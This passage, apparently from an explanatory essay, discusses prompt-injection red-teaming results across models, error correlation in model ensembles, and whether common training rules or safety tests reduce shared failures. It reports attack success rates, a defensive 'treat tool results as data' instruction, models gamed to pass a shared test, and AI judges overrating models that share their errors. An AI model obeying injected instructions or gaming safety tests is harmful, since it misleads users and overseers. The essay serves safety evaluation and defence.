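Even with these doubts, the results suggest a shared flaw that some makers have reduced much more than others. The highest attack success rate was 17 times the lowest. General ability did not explain the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Choosing a different model can therefore protect users considerably, although none of the 13 was immune.

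Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a large bug bounty.

Newer models do better on related tests. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The companies used different tests, so these figures cannot be used to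 rank their models.

Simon Willison (2026), who named prompt injection in 2022, agrees that training has made the attacks much harder to carry out. He still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts do not prove that a cleverer one would fail.

### What is a group of similar models worth?

Developers sometimes ask several AI agents the same question and combine their answers, as in N-version programming. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much the agents tend to fail on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together.

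If N agents each have an error variance of σ², and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For independent agents it would be σ²/N. The group is therefore worth this number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, N_eff is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. A thousand agents would raise it only slightly, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. The chance of a shared design failure similarly limited the benefit of extra programs.

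In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Ten copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Groups of up to 40 did no better.

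Begin and colleagues then studied preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns to favour the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. They compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this stage. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | N_eff of ten copies before | N_eff after |
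|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

In another pair of models, ρ rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version before preference optimization was barely better than guessing.

The comparison is good evidence that this stage increased the correlation in these models. But it compares copies of one model. If training makes a model answer more consistently, its copies repeat the same mistakes more often, even if the model has become no more like another company's. Simply making the copies of Llama choose their words less randomly had a similar effect, raising ρ from 0.54 to 0.85. Preference optimization also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent.

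The experiment also tested only models that were small by 2026 standards, and all the questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Models may share these misconceptions because they learned from the same websites.

Mixing model families lowered the correlation between agents. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, it averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents from ten such families would be worth about 2.2 independent agents. Five copies each of Llama and Qwen would be worth only about 1.9, because 20 of the 45 pairs would still be copies of the same model. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, was almost as effective as mixing families, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

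### Mistakes across companies

In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models from many companies. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

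More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even if different companies had made them. On the first leaderboard, having the same maker raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. But random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Some of the strongest models' shared "mistakes" may also come from errors in the answer key.

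In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which of 38 models would fail differently. They collected the models' replies to 100 unrelated prompts and measured how well pairs of replies compressed together, since texts with common patterns compress into less space. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they checked how often other models made the same mistake on each question. Models with fewer common patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest.

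When groups of five models chosen this way decided by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Once the researchers had accounted for these patterns, differences in meaning between the replies did not help to predict shared mistakes. A developer who wants useful diversity therefore has to measure it, because different company names and different-sounding answers are poor guides.

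Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that two programs pick random numbers between 0 and 1 and that half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random forecasts 1/12, so the correlation of the errors is:

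(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

A figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared bias. The multiple-choice studies are more convincing because they test whether models choose the same wrong answer.

### What would a common training rule or safety test add?

None of these studies tested a rule requiring every developer to train or test models in the same way, so we can only infer its effects. They would probably depend on what the developers had to share.

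A rule that required only preference optimization might change little, because developers already use it widely and could still apply it to different data. The Tulu experiment does not show whether the method makes different companies' models more alike.

A compulsory reward model would be riskier. A reward model scores an AI model's answers during training, and the AI model learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrated confident but wrong medical advice, for example, every developer's training would encourage such advice. The mistake would resemble a flaw that a specification requires, and buying a second company's model would give less protection.

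Theory supports part of this concern. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish failures caused by chance events during training from those caused by gaps in the data. Training several models on the same data can reduce joint failures of the first kind, but reducing the second kind generally requires more data. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a condition and a shared training set describes 3,000 people. The chance that the set includes nobody with the condition is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, in which case every model trained on it would have the same gap. If five developers each collected their own 3,000 people independently, the chance that all five missed the condition would be about one in three million.

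A common safety test has a better case. Imagine that five models all have the same dangerous behaviour, and that any test has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The developers can either use one test for all five models or five independent tests:

| | One common test | Five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one unsafe model passes | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that all five pass | 10% | 0.001% |
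| Average number that pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The common test is preferable if a single unsafe model could cause a disaster, even though it is no better at finding the problem. Independent tests are preferable if the main danger is that every model fails at once and leaves users without an alternative.

Shared tests also make models comparable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the competition, argues that such comparisons can show users how risky different models are (CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). A user could hardly have found a 17-fold difference from each company's own tests.

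Shared defences can also help. Reflection AI gave 11 models the same short instruction to treat tool results as data. Against one fixed attack, the attack's success rate fell from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent for the most vulnerable model and rose for none. Because the models share the flaw, one repair could help them all, but an attacker who found a way around it could use the same method against every model.

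The main risk of a common test is that developers train their models to pass it and overlook whatever it leaves out. Gray Swan's competition reduces this risk by using new scenarios in each round. Relying on a single AI judge is also risky, because it could miss the same mistake in every company's model. Kim and colleagues found that an AI model marking other models' answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them.

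A regulator could set the same limit on successful attacks for every model, check compliance with several tests that change over time, and let developers choose how to meet the limit. This would keep most of the benefits of a common standard without requiring a common reward model, whose mistakes could spread to every company's models.
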